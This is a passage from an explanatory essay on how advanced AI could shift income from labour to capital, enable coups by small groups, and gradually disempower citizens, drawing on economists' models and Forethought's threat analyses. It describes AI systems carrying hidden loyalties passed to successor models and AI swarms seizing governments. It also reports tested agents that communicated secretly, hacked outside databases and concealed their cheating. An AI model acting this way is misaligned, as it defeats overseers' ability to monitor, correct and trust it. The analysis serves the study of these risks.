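The argument also concerns only wages, and a government could give the revenue to workers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes this point in *Dos Capital*, but his main criticism is of Trammell and Patel. He thinks their conclusion obviously follows from their premises, but that they left several of those premises unstated. These include that people would remain the main owners of capital even though AI systems would be better investors, that courts would respect property claims of any size, and that people would stay in control of governments and of the machines. He doubts that all of these would hold if machines were so much more capable than people.

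If it did hold, Mowshowitz would worry less about inequality than Trammell and Patel do, because society would be so rich that a very small tax could give everyone an excellent standard of living. He sees nothing wrong with somebody else owning a galaxy, though he accepts that people are often right to fear great wealth because it leads to power. His points are consistent with a rising capital share, but they imply that the rise would matter only in worlds where human ownership still means something.

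### Wages when machines can do everything

Models of the transition give different predictions about wages because their assumptions about substitution and policy differ. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews several of these models. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) showed that the effects of worker-replacing AI on wages, unemployment and inequality depend on the elasticities and on how governments respond. Korinek and Suh (2024) described scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse.

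Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on (such as producing energy and food), from supplementary work, which could stay the same size while the economy grew (such as crafts or hospitality). Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people doing it without machines would hold back growth. Some supplementary work may stay with people.

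Wages stay above zero in this economy because computing power remains scarce, and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. People still do only the jobs that pay too little to be worth automating. The value of human work is therefore limited, while output grows with computing power, so the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

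The labour share could remain substantial for years after machines become able to do everything, because there may be too little computing power to replace all human work. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second and that one human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. Even on the lower figure, eight billion brains would exceed the computers by a factor of 80,000. However, the estimate for computers dates from 2023 and is already too low, and a machine may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

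Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much as they used to. In an efficient market they stay in the AI economy only if their work is worth at least that much there, so total wages can't be lower than before.

The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and the AI economy would bid up the price of both. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would also help expand their supply.

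The proof starts from an economy with no AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published commentary on the paper, point out that workers might not benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Thompson and colleagues add that rich owners might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth, which would violate the model's assumption of competitive pay.

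Even if total wages rose, some workers would lose income. If computing power limits automation, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is instead knowing how to automate, a breakthrough can let machines do the last task that only a certain group of workers could do. Those workers had been earning extra because their skill was scarce, and their pay drops at once to the cost of the machine.

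### If some work still needs people

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops Restrepo's assumption that machines could do all bottleneck work. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. In the paper's model, AI does all the cognitive work but can never do one essential kind of physical work. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 1, the labour share settles at the weight of physical work in production. With a weight of 0.3, workers would permanently receive 30% of national income, and their wages would grow as fast as the economy. If the two kinds of work were harder to substitute for each other, the labour share could even rise, because the physical work that only people can do would remain scarce.

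This protection lasts only as long as the bottleneck does. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn tasks from data, including data from other tasks. In the model, automation can stop partway or eventually reach every task. If it reaches every task, the capital share approaches 100% even if tasks are complements, because machines learn the scarce tasks too. But the share of tasks that people perform declines according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before.

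New kinds of work could also slow the fall in the labour share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40% on the assumption that automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% on the assumption that new tasks fully offset the automated ones. Past automation created many new tasks, but advanced AI could probably do most of the new ones as well.

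People may also want a human to do some things that a machine could do. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, called such work the relational sector. In his example, AI takes over a doctor's paperwork, but patients still pay the doctor to deliver the diagnosis and support them. He also described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human's print fell a lot, while the price of the AI's print didn't change. This suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, and that mass production may remove the extra value.

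In the same interview, Trammell was less definite than in the essay, saying that automating every other supply chain could raise or lower the capital share. If people soon had all the automated goods they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on one another's services, and wages could remain a large part of income. He still expects that share to become negligible, because new automated goods will keep appearing. A Mongolian economist of the distant past who assumed a fixed list of goods might have predicted that people would eventually have enough yurts and yogurt and spend everything else on singers, but people invented other things to buy. Trammell also expects those who never tire of what machines can make to save the most and come to own most of the wealth, so their tastes would count for more than other people's.

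### What would show the switch happening?

A change in s would be the most direct evidence, but economists struggle to estimate it promptly and consistently. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a project on which Trammell works, follows twelve other indicators of an economy in which labour no longer limits growth. Its July 2026 update found no decisive evidence of a change to such an economy.

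The project does rate the rising American capital share as "strong evidence", but its test is whether the share is higher than one would expect if its trend had stopped in 2010. A rise that started before modern AI can therefore count in full. Economists also disagree about whether the share has risen. Imas told Patel that, according to one paper, the labour share hasn't fallen at all if one keeps the accounting rules constant.

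A more specific test is whether any supply chain can run without people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than labour, counting all the suppliers involved. Suppliers are included because even a factory with almost no staff relies on people to design its machines and mine the metals. In the United States, capital's share for computers and electronics is about 50%, according to Trammell, and the lab finds it flat or slightly falling. If it approached 100%, machines would be making more machines without human labour. Higher profit margins could also raise this share, so one would also want to see output growing faster. Growth in output and productivity is still close to its usual range.

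Interest rates could rise before advanced AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect control of AI labour to go to whoever is rich when it arrives. They compete to own capital before then, and lenders demand more interest because money they lend doesn't buy a claim on future AI labour. In the model, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, instead of about 3% without this competition. The result depends on assuming that the total amount of AI labour is fixed and that wealth determines who gets it. Actual long-term rates, after inflation, are somewhat high but not clearly outside their historical range. This may be because savers don't expect advanced AI soon, or don't expect to need wealth to benefit from it.

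Wages would help economists tell which kind of switch was happening. If the capital share rose and real wages rose too, the result would resemble the example with s = 2, but falling real wages would suggest that machines had become close substitutes for people. To know whether the relational sector could support many workers, economists would need to measure how much more customers will pay to keep a person in each kind of job. Imas says that almost nobody has collected that data.

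## Could a small group use AI to take political power?

A president who wants to ignore a lost election still needs soldiers and officials to go along with it. If obedient AI systems replaced them, a court that ruled against him would have nobody to enforce its ruling.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of political power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. In *AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make such a coup easier: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty to someone, and very strong AI that only a few people can use. All three require AI far more capable than anything available in 2025. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI might surpass the best humans at weapons design, persuasion, political strategy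 and hacking within a few years, and that he worries about how few people might control it.

### AI systems that obey one leader

Before a head of state or a general could use this route, AI systems would have to replace many of the soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. The systems would also have to follow the leader's orders even when those orders broke the law.

Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default. Armed forces know that the chain of command matters, and any plan for robot soldiers that answered to one person would attract a lot of scrutiny. But heads of state often formally command the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to ask for systems that follow their orders. If war seems close, the army may also deploy the systems before anyone has decided how they should respond to an unlawful order.

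It is hard to settle whether an order is legal, even without a crisis. Suppose a president dissolves parliament and claims that the constitution allows it, while the judges of the highest court disagree with one another. An AI system trained to obey both the law and the president would have no clear instruction to follow. To prevent coups, it would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal, and commanders may not want to trust a machine with that judgement. Today's military systems follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their human operators, but this would no longer work if AI replaced those operators.

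Automation could also make a coup harder. Human soldiers decide for themselves under pressure, and some join whichever side seems to be winning. Thousands of copies of one AI system would probably all decide the same way. If developers had reliably trained the system to refuse unlawful orders, a plotter would have no wavering soldiers to win over. But a single flaw would affect every copy. The people who write the system's rules and those who check them would make the decisive choices long before any coup.

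A leader could weaken democracy just by automating the ministries. Governments leave many laws partly unenforced because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could replace officials with AI that examines every opponent's tax returns and ignores his friends', and there would be no employees to leak the plan. According to Qureshi, Hadshar also doubts that checks and balances, which developed to work at human speed, would hold up against a large AI workforce. For example, the government could issue a hundred more decrees in the six months a court needs to strike down one.

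### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while secretly working for someone else. A senior executive at an AI company is best placed to create one, although an employee, an official or a foreign government could try. The executive would not need authority over the army. If the company's AI systems built their own successors, a loyalty hidden in one generation could pass to the next, and eventually to systems that the company sold to the armed forces.

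In 2025 it would have been very difficult to train a hidden goal into a model unnoticed. Researchers had trained models to conceal a goal until a particular condition arose, but this took a lot of technical work and the deception was crude and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues therefore link the danger to the automation of AI research, which would leave few people to see what an executive was doing. Independent auditors could still inspect a model and its training data, but they would struggle if their own AI tools were much weaker than the company's or if the company withheld the data.

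The evidence for this is limited. Laboratory demonstrations show that a model can hide a goal, but not that the goal would survive several generations of retraining and years of use by a suspicious customer. The executive would face the same uncertainty, because he could not openly test an army's loyalty without revealing his plan.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Even if soldiers and officials remained human, a few people might gain power by having far better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer projects to have the best AI, and fewer people within each project to have access to it. Rising costs may reduce the number of companies that can compete, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Within a project, managers may let only a few senior people use dangerous abilities. Many researchers currently need access to the best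 models to do their jobs, but they would no longer need it if AI did the research.

Those few people could have an enormous workforce. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. They assume that such a system would need no more computation than a human brain, which may be wrong.

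A head of state, a senior official or a company leader could use this workforce to plan political strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons. The main obstacle would be other people with similar AI, since the groups could keep one another in check. But equal access might not be enough. Stead and Hobbs point out that some actors can combine AI with other resources. A government, for example, may already have a security apparatus it can turn on citizens who have the same model but no police force.

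The three dangers can also reinforce one another. In a fictional scenario by Davidson and colleagues, the director of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to build a secret loyalty to him into everything the project makes, and no outside body has AI good enough to detect it. When the president later moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the army's robots obey the director. This could happen only if the government had put its most advanced AI research under one man and every inspection missed the hidden loyalty.

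### What past coups suggest

Coup plotters have often needed little force. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and according to *AI-enabled coups*, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. The plotters had to keep the rest of the army from intervening, not defeat it. They often did this by making their victory look inevitable, because an officer who believes everyone else has accepted the new government has little reason to fight it.

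Soldiers in established democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so military coups there are rare. Coups elsewhere are therefore a poor guide to how safe these countries would be if they automated their armies. Those coups do suggest that a plotter could succeed by controlling a fraction of the forces if the rest hesitated.

An elected leader can also remove the checks on his power one at a time until nobody can oppose him. Political scientists call this an executive coup or self-coup. Davidson's best example, in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), is Venezuela. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, and it is hard to name the day the coup took place.

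Venezuela's leaders did this without AI, but they needed soldiers and officials to keep cooperating, and AI could remove that need. Davidson picked a case in which the process was completed, so we can't learn from it how often courts, voters or officials stop such leaders earlier.

AI could also make coups more likely indirectly. Researchers have linked social upheaval to coups, and mass job losses could cause a lot of it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy emerge because countries benefited from having educated, free populations, and that AI seems likely to reverse this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody plotted to take it.

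### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post that also ran in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If there is a 50% chance that both happen, the overall risk is about 12% plus the risk from all other cases.

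Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government working with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total.

These numbers combine the author's gut estimates with the output of a simple model. The model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so neither is an independent check on the other. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. Suppose a plotter must get past four obstacles. With a 50% chance at each, he succeeds about 6% of the time, but with a 70% chance at each, he succeeds about 24% of the time. It would be hard to show that either set of guesses is better. The author acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

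Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise probabilities of AI catastrophe in general, and recommends examining the pathways and assumptions behind them. Its two authors come from debates about environmental risk and claim no special knowledge of AI. Their criticism is a fair one of the 23% total, but it applies less to the list of routes, because nonplus explains how each would happen and which questions would most change the estimates. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than any of the numbers, although it too depends on one person's judgement.

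The 23% also differs from the probability of a coup. It excludes a junta of forty generals and a dictator who loses power after ten years, but it could include an autocrat who already rules at home and whose country overtakes the democracies in AI without a coup. 80,000 Hours reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. It also reports that no country produces more than a quarter of world output, so a national ruler would need an enormous technological lead to control everyone's future.

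### Could a government stop a company?

The estimate for company leaders is fairly low because, as nonplus argues, a company would have to get past its own government. The government can see that the company is becoming too powerful and can stop it, for example by sending police to a data centre. The company has no comparable force.

This advantage could disappear if the government waited too long. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) expects police forces and armies to rely increasingly on AI to protect themselves from other people's AI. If one company's systems were far ahead of all others, the government might have to depend on that company for its defence. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the armed forces. Whether the government acted in time would depend on how much it knew about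 the company's private systems and whether it was willing to confront a firm it already needed.

One of Cotra's readers thinks it much more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch will then decide what values their models follow. This is a good reply to the claim that a company could overpower a state, but the danger then comes from the head of government instead. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying on CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He suggested some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments. Amodei has an obvious interest in not handing over his company, but he could still be right.

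A president and a company leader who worked together could combine the company's AI systems, and the people who understand them, with the president's legal authority and command of the army. The president would also have no reason to use the government's powers against the company, which would remove the obstacle that nonplus considers most important.

### Would competition between developers help?

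No developer had a clear lead on public tests in late 2026. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's Capabilities Index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index. Cotra wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. If this continued, a company leader who tried to use AI against the state would face opponents with AI about as good as his.

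Cotra worries that a lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If AI made research twenty times faster, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would be ahead by five years of progress at today's pace. The rival would speed up as well, but later. Nobody knows whether research could accelerate that much, because experiments require chips and time as well as ideas.

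Public test scores may also fail to show differences between developers. In Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), James Tillman describes models whose answers keep improving when they use far more computing power per task than they did in training. For example, a model that used at most 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem in training might give still better answers with a million. A company with many chips could then get results on a few important problems that most users of the same model couldn't afford. Evaluators would also find it harder to rule out a dangerous ability, since it might appear only when the model uses a very large amount of computing power.

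Tillman expects the largest improvements in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where progress is easy to check. It is harder to check whether a political plan is getting better. A plotter with a lot of computing power might therefore gain a large advantage in hacking before gaining a comparable one in persuasion or strategy.

Hacking was already a public concern by December 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that three American government bodies responsible for cybersecurity and intelligence issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Many separate organisations knew about the problem and were responding to it, rather than one group secretly holding an advantage. But Mowshowitz also thinks that some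 future AI advances would be more dangerous if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. That lead may give defenders time to prepare, though it could also help a group plotting to take power.

### From capability to control of a country

An AI system that can design a weapon can't use it until somebody builds it. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. They add that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress. Building an army today is slow and visible, but Davidson and colleagues argue that if AI automated both design and manufacturing, a company could do it quickly and secretly, since no workers would be there to report it. The claim about secrecy seems weaker than the claim about speed, because even without a whistleblower,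 a government can notice the land, metal and electricity that factories use.

A plotter who hacked existing military robots would not need factories to build them, but could do this only after the army had automated much of its force. Only a leader who already had an office or a party could use AI to win elections and exploit legal loopholes, though this would require no robots.

After taking the capital, the group would also have to govern the country. Past coup leaders could take over a working civil service, most of whose members wanted to keep their jobs. A new ruler would likewise depend on people if they still ran the country. An advantage in hacking or weapons might be enough to start a coup, but the ruler could ignore the population permanently only if AI could also do most of the population's work.

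Some well-informed people think the necessary abilities could arrive soon. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that a swarm of AI systems outside human control might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously led safety work at the American government's main AI agency. He is concerned with AI acting against everyone's wishes, but a person who could control such systems could use them for the same purpose. Mowshowitz also thinks AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, though he says it might not. These are forecasts, and nobody has shown that an AI system can take or keep control of a country.

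The most relevant incident of 2026 involved AI agents that OpenAI was testing. As Breakthrough Journal describes, they used message boards to communicate secretly, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. This gives some support to the forecasts, since the agents were clearly capable hackers. But they also violated their instructions, which would worry a potential dictator. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup might succeed with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that the systems might then seize power for themselves.

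## Could most people lose their influence without a coup?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, with no seizure of power. It could happen even if every law stayed in force and every election took place on schedule. Many who expect this argue that ordinary people gained political rights because rulers needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so those rights may not last if rulers stop needing them.

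### Why rulers have needed people

Dean Ball (2026) argues that people can be on the way to disempowerment while they continue to vote. Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and made the argument in a personal capacity, in the September essay that launched the company's AI Futures blog. He quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have "nothing to support them but" opinion, because the governed are many and the rulers few, so force is always on the side of the governed. Hume added that even a sultan who drove his subjects like animals had to lead his own guards like men, through their opinions. A ruler with robot police and tax revenue from data centres would have no guards to persuade and little need to tax anyone's wages.

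The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave an influential account of how rulers' dependence led to voting rights. As Trammell and Patel summarise it, industrialisation gave economic power to many workers who could easily organise. The theory also explains why workers demanded the vote and not just money. An elite frightened by mass protests may promise redistribution, but it can break that promise once the protests end. Extending the vote makes the promise harder to break, because the poorer majority can then demand redistribution at every election.

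Suppose an elite owns 100 units of wealth and believes that a revolt would have a 30% chance of taking all of it. On average, the elite does better by giving up anything less than 30 units than by facing the revolt. If surveillance and armed drones cut the revolt's chance of success to 2%, that threshold falls to 2 units. In this example, people have bargaining power because they can threaten a revolt. Being needed at work helps them make that threat, since workers can strike and already know one another, but there may be other ways to make it.

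Military history offers some support for the claim about soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites research by McInnes and colleagues on the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and power became centralised. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, after which power spread out and economic inequality fell. Many other things changed over the same centuries, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

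### How the losses could reinforce one another

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions serving their interests through explicit controls, such as votes and purchases, and through implicit influence, because firms, governments and cultures can't function unless people take part. For example, tax officials who think a new rule is cruel will enforce it badly. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

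In the economy, a firm replaces workers with AI because a rival that did so first would undercut it. It replaces managers too once they slow the system down. People who earn less also have less say, as customers, over what firms produce. Drago and Laine extend this process to the chief executive, whom the board replaces because AI can keep track of the whole company and a person can't. They call this the most speculative part of their account.

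Culture has depended on people too, since a story or a political idea spread only if people chose to repeat it. AI systems could write and circulate most of what people read, and could exploit readers' psychological weaknesses. AI could also take over government administration while AI companies supplied the government's revenue. The resulting bureaucracy might be very efficient and almost impossible for citizens to influence.

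People can normally use one of these areas to correct another. Voters regulate firms, journalists expose ministers, and customers abandon a company that behaves badly. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all these corrections would weaken together. Suppose voters back a proposal to slow automation. AI companies pay for the campaign against it, AI systems produce most of the commentary people see, and officials rely on AI forecasts that use economic growth as the measure of success. The proposal fails, the companies grow, and the next attempt is harder. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

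None of this requires AI that disobeys its operators. It doesn't require a ruling class either, because competition could push owners to hand over their own decisions to AI. *against the permanent underclass*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that returns on capital will rise sharply but gives reasons to doubt that capitalists could make themselves a permanent elite, since somebody would have to protect their property, keep a monopoly on violence and keep the computers running. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, expects that AI systems will soon usurp the few people who command them, which would require disobedient AI.

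### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine look for evidence in rentier states, whose governments already have a source of income that needs few workers, usually oil. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools, roads and reliable courts, but one that relies on oil revenue needs to invest only enough to get the oil to a port.

Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would gain nothing by funding schools. A government that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might also fall behind countries that did not.

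They expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil states still need people to run the ministries and the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries before demand for oil falls or the wells run dry. AI could do the work of the ministries and the army, and it won't run out.

The "resource curse" does not affect all oil states equally. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt buy people off with public services, while rulers who feel safe keep the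 money. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can always go back to repression, and that AI surveillance would leave him with less to fear.

Norway did better than either. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and a critical press before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019) as finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

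This result gives citizens of established democracies, including the United States, more reason for hope than Drago and Laine's general argument suggests. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Norway's experience therefore does not show whether a democracy would survive if its government needed nobody's labour.

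It is also uncertain how much of the resource curse is caused by the resources themselves. Researchers can measure a country's dependence on resources as resource income relative to its whole economy or its government's budget. But a badly run country has few other industries and collects little tax, so it will look dependent even if the resources did no harm. Studies that follow countries before and after a discovery avoid part of this problem, because finding oil is partly luck. It is only partly luck because companies choose where to drill and governments choose whether to let them.

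The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of Drago and Laine's main examples, illustrates the difficulty. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and in 2024 about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Untapped minerals provide no revenue, so they can't free a ruler from depending on his people. Mining supplies about a third of the state's revenue, but oil supplies a similar share in Norway. The World Bank, which Drago and Laine quote, attributes the poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Mineral wealth may have contributed to all three, but the figures alone can't establish that.

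### Elections without much influence

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes how a future United States might keep its elections while a few people make the important decisions. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, with help from biased AI systems run by the big technology companies. Only candidates who approve of what the companies are doing get through. Nobody has a job, so whoever offers the most attractive handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and are happy to go along with this. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everybody else believes.

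Hadshar worries that voters would accept this without understanding what was going on, either because things were changing too fast or because powerful people were deliberately confusing them. They would also have less to bargain with. Labour has been an unusually secure form of leverage because a government can lock a worker up but can't take her labour and give it to someone else.

AI could also make voters better informed. *Building Political Superintelligence* cites Snyder and Strömberg's study of American newspapers, which found that where the press covered politics more, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. An AI assistant that read every bill for a citizen might have a larger effect. The benefit would depend on who decided what the assistant should look for, the citizen or the company that supplied it.

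Hadshar describes a state that a few people have captured. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, argue that the state could also become too weak. They build on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty lasts only while the state and society keep each other in balance. Outside the corridor is either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that is too strong, or an "absent Leviathan", one too weak to govern (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state). *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the United States inside the corridor, China since 1949 and Iran since 1979 on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of Congo among the absent states.

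AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Cheap surveillance would strengthen the state, while powerful AI in private hands could let companies or armed groups ignore it. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to have these effects by changing individual officials' decisions, the structure of agencies and how voters' views reach the government. If a benefits officer can waive a penalty for a sick claimant, for example, automation would move that discretion to whoever configures the system.

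Weak states also complicate the comparison with oil. A government that can't run schools will serve its people badly whatever its incentives are, so some of the poverty in resource-rich countries may come from governments' inability to help rather than their indifference.

### Would voters let it happen?

Some writers call the people who would lose out a "permanent underclass". *Asterisk*'s "Beware the Permanent Periphery" points out that these people have considerable political power today. The American government could tax or expropriate the leading AI companies, or ban automation outright. The companies know this, so they have a reason to support concessions before voters demand something worse. People whose wages fall keep their right to vote, and they can still bring claims in court if they lose their jobs.

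Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to limit income taxes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

Pensioners seem to show that people can have influence without working. Borretti lists this among the reasons his own fears might not come true, since he considers older people the most powerful group in Western countries even though most of them don't have jobs. Governments also pay for the care of people who will never work again. Drago and Laine's claim that a government would have no incentive to fund schools therefore assumes that votes have already stopped mattering.

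But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and whose taxes and services the government still needs. Their example shows that a large minority can keep its influence without economic leverage, not that a whole population could. Borretti replies that a democracy that did not need its voters would survive mainly through inertia and would be fragile.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think such fears repeat Karl Marx's mistake. Marx saw wages under pressure and capital accumulating in a few hands, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time, inequality fell and political power spread. Democracies built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil, and nobody could have worked out the details of these solutions in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and elections to produce solutions again, although they accept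 that institutions may need radical changes. One problem would be AI voters that anybody could copy cheaply.

The same history fits Drago and Laine's account. Industrial countries needed educated workers and prosperous customers, so economic incentives favoured the reforms that proved Marx wrong. The disagreement is over whether democratic institutions would have produced those reforms without that need. Evidence from the industrial era can't settle this because the institutions and the need were both present.

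Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. They describe many ways one loss leads to another, but hardly any ways people notice and push back. People might even react to what they expect AI to do before it can do it, much as frightened customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money. Jedlička argues that such reactions could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

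This is a good reason to doubt that people's influence would decline smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because a government that fears unrest might respond with more surveillance. Timing is also a problem for the public, because strikes are most effective while employers still need workers, when most people have the least reason to think their influence is in danger.

### Power from being able to disrupt

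Trammell and Patel question whether people need to be useful to keep their influence. They argue that power can come from being "necessary for production" or from being "sufficient for destruction", and that the ability to destroy could remain widespread after labour is no longer needed. For example, AI might help many people make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel don't want citizens to be able to devastate the world, but they think some arrangement could leave ordinary people with enough power to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit. Societies could likewise find a deliberate substitute for the power that work used to provide.

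In the earlier example, the elite made concessions because a revolt had a 30% chance of succeeding, whether or not the rebels had jobs. So Trammell and Patel are right that people don't strictly need to be economically useful to have influence. But Drago and Laine expect AI to directly reduce the chance of a successful revolt, by letting a government detect nearly every threat early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

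The power to destroy is also a poor substitute for a vote. A strike succeeds only if many people agree to join it, so it shows something about what a large group wants. One person with a virus can make threats without anyone else's agreement, and the most reckless people would have the most influence. Ball, who wants to prevent any small group from dominating the rest, also rejects a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions. Trammell and Patel don't say what safer arrangement would give the public a credible threat.

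### Which claims can evidence test?

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. They say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when budgets look more like those of Norway, the Democratic Republic of Congo or Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 75% of revenue. This is easy to measure, but Norway and Congo have similar shares and almost opposite outcomes. A change in revenue would show that a government depended less on its people's work, but not that it treated them worse.

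Government spending would be a better test. If the incentive argument is right, governments that come to rely less on taxing wages should cut spending on education and health, even after researchers adjust for changes in the number of children and sick people. Goldstein and Salib's argument implies that democracies would instead expand support as wages became less important. Researchers could compare countries where reliance on wage taxes falls at different speeds, and check whether established democracies do better, as they did after finding oil.

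Hadshar's scenario is harder to test, because contented voters and powerless voters may behave the same way. Researchers could study disputes in which most voters want something that AI companies oppose, and record who gets their way and whether the pattern changes as automation spreads. They would need to start soon. Rich people and companies already have more influence than ordinary voters, so without a record of today's disputes, nobody could tell how much AI had added to that influence.

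## Which divisions of AI's gains are unjust?

Even if voters keep enough influence to decide how to share AI's gains, they must still judge which divisions are fair. Philosophers disagree about this, and an example helps show how. In a country of 100 people, 50 are poor, 40 have middle incomes and 10 are rich. Advanced AI could lead the country to outcome A, B or C. The incomes are adjusted for changes in prices.

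| | Today | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the 50 poor | 10 | 12 | 40 | 35 |
| Income of each of the 40 middling | 40 | 40 | 60 | 35 |
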